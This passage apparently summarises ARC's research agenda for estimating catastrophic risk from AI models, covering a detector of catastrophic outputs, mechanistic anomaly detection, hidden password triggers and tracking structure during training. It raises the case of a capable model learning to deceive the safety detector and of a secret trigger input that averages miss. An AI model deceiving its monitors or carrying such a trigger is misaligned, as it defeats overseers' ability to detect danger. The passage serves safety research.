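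Even a perfect estimator needs a definition of catastrophe. ARC proposes to define it with a detector, perhaps built from other AI systems, that examines what the model does. A more capable model might learn to deceive the detector, which would make the estimate too low. To address this, ARC wants to detect when an output looks safe for an unusual reason, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. This is currently little more than a hope, as the same researcher can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

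An average can also fail to reveal a secret password like the one in the fifth check, because a single request out of 10^2000 has practically no effect on it. ARC therefore wants to search for the distribution of inputs with the highest estimated risk and train the model on that distribution. This works only if the search can describe inputs that nobody can produce, such as a password protected by encryption.

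Cryptography implies that, for some programs, no efficient analysis of the finished code can reveal how they work. ARC therefore proposes to follow training and record each piece of structure as it forms. If this takes as much computation as the training, it doubles the total, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. A regulator who receives only the finished weights may then have to depend on the developer for the explanation.
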